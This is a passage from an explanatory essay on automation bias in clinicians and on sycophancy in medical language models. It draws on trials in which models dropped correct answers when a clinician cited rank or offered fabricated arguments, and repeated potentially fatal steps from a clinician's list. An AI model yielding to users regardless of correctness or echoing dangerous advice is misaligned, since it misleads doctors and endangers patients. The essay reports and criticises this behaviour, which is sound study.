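Doctors could also judge each case before they see the system's output. In interviews for *Nothing works without the doctor*, a large proportion of physicians said they preferred this order, but their preference isn't evidence that it helps. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who gave their own analysis first scored three points lower than those who saw GPT-4's first. The researchers had not planted any errors, so the result provides little evidence on whether judging first protects against wrong advice. It does suggest that judging first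 may reduce the benefit of good advice, or at least doesn't add to it.

A more certain advantage of judging first is that it leaves a record. If Dr Parker writes down her plan before opening PE-TER's recommendation, the hospital can later see how often she changed her plans and whether the changes were for the better.

### How much protection review provides

None of this shows that clinicians do worse overall with AI. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions in their main set wrong, and Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of their cases. In the example of the three doctors, copying the system gains 20 percentage points when it is right and loses 40 when it is wrong. Because the loss is twice the gain, copying is better than ignoring the system only if it is wrong in less than one-third of cases. A trial with errors in half of the cases would make copying look harmful even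 if the system was wrong in practice in only one case in ten.

Planted errors also occur in different kinds of cases from natural ones. A researcher can put a mistake into an easy case that the doctor would have got right alone. Real systems probably make more of their mistakes in difficult cases, where the doctor might have been wrong anyway, so following the system is less likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one. But these mistakes may be harder to notice.

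Studies that measure both the benefits and the harms of AI advice often find a net gain. In the 2023 trial that Janhonen and colleagues describe, AI improved clinicians' overall accuracy even though nearly half of their remaining errors were associated with its bad advice. A pathology system also improved readers' overall results but led them to follow wrong suggestions in hard cases. Screening with AI found more cancers in the large Swedish trial, although readers in the British breast-screening experiment had trouble with the cancers that AI missed.

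Automation bias may also be weaker in ordinary care than in experiments. In a randomised trial with real patients, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments and found no systematic difference between notes written with its help and notes written without it. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the result would have been the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot or copied assessments that matched what they would have written anyway.

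The evidence is more damaging to the idea that human review is a reliable safeguard. Suppose a hospital expects an AI system to miss 100 cancers and relies on its radiologists to find them. If they performed like the British readers, they would catch about 71 of those cancers when reading without AI, but about 39 when reading with it. The study was too small, and its cases too unusual, to give those numbers much weight elsewhere, but any hospital that estimates the value of review from doctors' unaided accuracy risks overestimating it.

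A hospital could measure this by mixing old cases with known diagnoses into the normal workload, including some that the system got wrong, and recording how many of those errors its doctors corrected. It would need to tell doctors about this in advance and make sure that no real patient's care depended on a test case. If the doctors corrected very few errors, the hospital could stop counting their signature as a second check and use their time where it made more difference.

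Dr Parker has at least formed her own view, which is that she would rather monitor her patient than give the full dose. Automation bias is a greater danger for a patient whose doctor reads PE-TER's recommendation first and never considers an alternative. Counts of conflicts between doctors and AI wouldn't include that case, and a rule giving the doctor the final say wouldn't help the patient.

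## When the AI system gives way to the doctor

Clinicians can follow an AI system too readily, but some systems also change their recommendations too readily when a clinician disagrees. If PE-TER ran on a language model and Dr Parker told it she preferred to monitor the patient, it might drop its recommendation of a full dose. She could then mistake its agreement for a second opinion.

Older medical software rarely gives way to the doctor. A network that labels scans gives the same output whatever the radiologist thinks, which is why Kempt and Nagel complained in 2021 that a doctor's reasons can't change a system's answer. But a language model produces each reply from the whole conversation, so any opinion the doctor states becomes part of its input. Developers also train these models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. As a result,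 the models tend to agree with users whether or not the users are right, which researchers call sycophancy.

### Evidence, argument and rank

An AI system is sometimes right to change its answer. If Dr Parker adds that her patient bled badly on anticoagulants last year, and the system had no record of this, its recommendation should probably change. The fact would matter just as much if a medical student had typed it. But if she writes only that she is a senior doctor and disagrees, she has added nothing about the patient.

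A doctor's rank is some evidence that she is right, because senior doctors are usually right more often than students. Suppose a system puts the chance of a clot at 20%, and its errors are independent of the doctor's. If a specialist with 90% sensitivity and specificity reports a clot, the chance should rise to about 69%. If a student with 60% sensitivity and specificity reports one, it should rise to about 27%. The system should not give rank more weight than the person's accuracy justifies, or discount a good reason because a junior person gave it. A chatbot also usually can't check a user's rank.

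*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a clinician's rank affects a language model's answers. Three models were given 308 multiple-choice questions about patients, similar in difficulty to American medical licensing exams, and told which answer a clinician had chosen. GPT-4o gave the same wrong answer as a medical student in 5.9% of cases and the same wrong answer as a specialist in 16.7%. The rate rose from 5.6% to 14.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, and from 6.6% to 9.9% for Qwen3.7-plus.

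With no clinician's opinion, GPT-4o got 28.6% of the questions wrong, or about 7% for each of the four wrong options. A student's support for a wrong answer made GPT-4o slightly less likely to choose it, at 5.9%, so that figure doesn't mean the model was yielding to students. A specialist's support more than doubled the likelihood.

Two of the three models were also less accurate when a student had chosen the right answer than when they were given no opinion. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 4.2, while Qwen3.7-plus's rose by 0.6. These drops are harder to defend than the extra trust in specialists, because a student's choice should count against an answer only if students do worse than guessing. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell when the right answer came from a physician at a rural hospital, and rose when it came from one at a prestigious academic centre.

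In another experiment, GPT-4o answered first, and a clinician then told it that a different answer was correct. The table shows how often GPT-4o switched to the clinician's answer.

| What the clinician added | Switched from right to wrong | Switched from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| Professional rank | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| An argument | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| Both | 38.7% | 97.8% |

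Arguments had a much larger effect than rank, but some of the arguments were unsound. The researchers had asked GPT-4o itself to write plausible justifications for the wrong answers. The model accepted good arguments about three times as often as these fabricated ones, so it had some ability to tell them apart, but it still gave up a right answer in nearly a third of cases.

Rank also had less influence in some conversations. Zhu and colleagues repeated the same challenge for ten turns without naming another answer. GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer at some point in 22.7% of cases when the user simply disagreed, but in 8.3% when the user claimed to be a senior physician. The experiments kept the facts about each patient fixed, so they can't show how well a model would respond if Dr Parker told it about an earlier bleed.

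### What the doctor's opinion adds and removes

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, used harder cases, taken from 61 case records in the New England Journal of Medicine. They tested eight models with different amounts of reasoning, making 21 versions in all. Each version listed possible diagnoses and next steps, first from the case alone and then with a clinician's list as well. They instructed it not to mimic the clinician.

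When the clinician's list came from experts and included the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. When the researchers removed the correct diagnosis from the clinician's list and replaced the next steps with poor ones, the models included the correct diagnosis an average of 5.4 points less often than they had alone. GPT-4o had the largest drop, 29.8 points, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro was essentially unaffected.

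These averages don't show that doctors' input does four times as much good as harm. A model can improve its score by copying the right diagnosis from an expert who already had it. If a doctor has missed the diagnosis and the model then omits it too, she loses the suggestion she most needed. The models did rank the correct diagnosis first more often after expert input, which could help a doctor choose between several possibilities. Lopez and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the models reasoned better or copied the experts.

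The models also copied dangerous advice. Clinicians had rated the harm each poor next step could cause. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal ones at least once in 20 runs, compared with 25.9% for GPT-5 and 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, both on their highest reasoning settings. A doctor might become more confident in her own dangerous plan if she saw it repeated in what looked like an independent analysis.

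### Yielding too easily and too rarely

Lopez and colleagues then had a simulated doctor argue with the models. The doctor argued for the right diagnosis if a model had chosen the wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis if it had chosen the right one. The first two columns of figures below show how often three versions gave way. The last two apply those rates to disagreements in which the doctor and the model are equally likely to be right.

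| Model | Gave way to a doctor who was right | Gave way to a doctor who was wrong | Chance the doctor is right if the model gives way | Chance the doctor is right if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 51% | Near 0% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% | 65% | 20% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26% | 6% | 81% | 44% |

Before the argument, the doctor has a 50% chance of being right. If GPT-4o then agrees with her, the chance rises only to 51%. Its agreement is no longer an independent check, because it would almost certainly have agreed even if she were wrong. She should take notice when it doesn't give way, but she can't rely on this warning, because it appears in only 3% of the cases where she is wrong.

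GPT-5 with reasoning has the opposite problem. Its agreement is informative but rare, and when the doctor argued for the right diagnosis, it kept its own wrong one about three-quarters of the time. If doctors were right in 60 of 100 conflicts, this version would end up with the right diagnosis in about 53, compared with 74 for GPT-5 without reasoning. If doctors were right in only 20, the version with reasoning would do better, with about 80 right diagnoses to 61. How firmly a model should hold to its answer therefore depends on how often the doctors who disagree with it are right.

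The simulated doctor's arguments were short and polished, unlike most of what a busy doctor types. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently, although Zhu and colleagues found similar effects of rank in a 2026 model.

Some remedies are simple, such as adding a statement that the clinician is not confident in her reasoning. When Lopez and colleagues did this, GPT-5 without reasoning regained the accuracy it had lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. A doctor who is confidently wrong won't volunteer such a statement, so the hospital's software would have to add it every time. The statement also didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

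Another remedy is to run the same case 20 times and keep only the steps that appear in more than half of the runs. On average across the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3% and kept about 73% of the experts' helpful steps.

The most direct remedy is still to withhold the doctor's answer from the system until it has recorded its own. If Dr Parker later gives PE-TER a new fact and the recommendation changes, the record will show which fact changed it.

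None of this would reduce Dr Parker's authority, since she can have the final say over a recommendation that still differs from hers. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that 99% of physicians surveyed by the company Sermo said physicians should keep the final say over AI-assisted recommendations.

### When a patient brings a chatbot's advice

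Patients now consult chatbots before and after they see a doctor, and public figures disagree about how far to trust the chatbots. In September 2026 the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI can offer a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", as Landi (2026) reports in *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*. John Whyte of the American Medical Association wants patients to use AI to complement their doctor's advice, not replace it, according to O'Reilly in *5 prompts to help patients get the most out of AI chatbots*. His advice is sensible, but it doesn't cover cases where the two conflict.

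A chatbot may have been trained on more medical text than any doctor could read, but its only information about a patient's illness is what the patient tells it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the Oxford study that Emanuel and Baker-Butler criticised, shows how much this matters (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026). Its 1,298 British participants read a written scenario, named possible conditions and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024, while the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

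People with a chatbot chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than people without one, and were worse at naming a relevant condition. The models chose the right course in 56.3% of cases when given the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers studied closely, the person's first message left out important information. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

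The general practitioner Helen Salisbury concluded in the BMJ that chatbots reach the right diagnosis in only 35% of cases when they deal with real people (*AI medical chatbots*, 2026). That figure measures people's final answers. The chatbots had named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, so some people received the right suggestion and didn't use it. But only about a third of the conditions the chatbots mentioned were relevant, which made the right one hard to pick out.

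Bean and colleagues' results suggest that a doctor contradicted by a chatbot should ask to see the patient's conversation with it, though the study didn't test this situation. The patient may have left out a symptom, or told the chatbot about one that never came up in the consultation. The doctor should also check whether the patient began by reporting another doctor's diagnosis. If models respond to patients' reports as they do to clinicians' lists, a chatbot that agrees with that diagnosis may only be repeating it.

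Open disagreement from an AI system may lower patients' opinion of their doctor. Shannon's *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had a stress-management session with a doctor simulated by a language model. When an AI system disagreed with the doctor, they thought the doctor lazier and were more uncertain. Real patients may be more forgiving of a doctor they know. A chatbot that hid a serious concern to protect the doctor's reputation would also be putting the patient second.

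### What the chatbot should do

When a chatbot's answer differs from the doctor's advice, it could repeat that advice, give its own answer with reasons, or recommend a second opinion. Developers' published rules give only general guidance. *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots* (Ruprecht, 2026) reports that OpenAI's usage policies forbid people to use its services for "tailored advice" without consulting a licensed professional. This rule is for users, and a patient who has just seen a doctor has arguably followed it.

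Documents that describe how models should behave are more relevant. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say its models should not be sycophantic, and the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says seeking the truth can mean disagreeing with experts. These principles are reasons not to simply repeat the doctor's view, but they don't specify how a chatbot should express a disagreement to a patient.

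A woman's doctor diagnoses a migraine in the morning and tells her to rest. That evening she tells a chatbot that the pain reached its worst within seconds and that her neck is now stiff. The doctor may never have heard about the sudden start, and the stiff neck may be new. The chatbot should tell her to go to an emergency department now, explain that a sudden severe headache can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, and suggest that she describe exactly how it began. If it repeated the doctor's advice, she might stay at home with a bleed, and if it advised a second opinion without saying how soon, she might book an appointment for next week.

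The answer changes if the doctor has sent her to hospital and the chatbot's output suggests a migraine. If missing a bleed is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, she should go whenever the chance of a bleed is above 1%, and a chatbot that can't examine her will rarely have grounds for a lower estimate. KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots treated 52% of emergencies as less serious than they were. OpenAI objected that the study didn't reflect how people really use ChatGPT. Even so, a chatbot should need much stronger grounds to remove a warning from a doctor's advice than to add one.

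A routine choice of drug is less urgent. Suppose a doctor prescribes amlodipine for high blood pressure, and the chatbot would have suggested ramipril. Both are standard treatments. Repeating the doctor's view would do little harm, but the patient would learn nothing about the alternative. Sending him to a second doctor would waste an appointment. The chatbot could say that ramipril is another common choice, explain how the side effects differ, and suggest asking why the doctor preferred amlodipine. The reason might be that ramipril once made the patient's face swell, which he forgot to tell the chatbot. Whyte thinks chatbots can be good at preparing questions for a doctor, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*.

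He should keep taking the amlodipine until he has asked. But suppose the doctor had prescribed ramipril to a woman who then told the chatbot that she was pregnant. Ramipril can harm an unborn baby, so she shouldn't wait until her next appointment to ask about it. The chatbot should explain the danger and tell her to call her doctor or a pharmacist that day, before taking the next dose.
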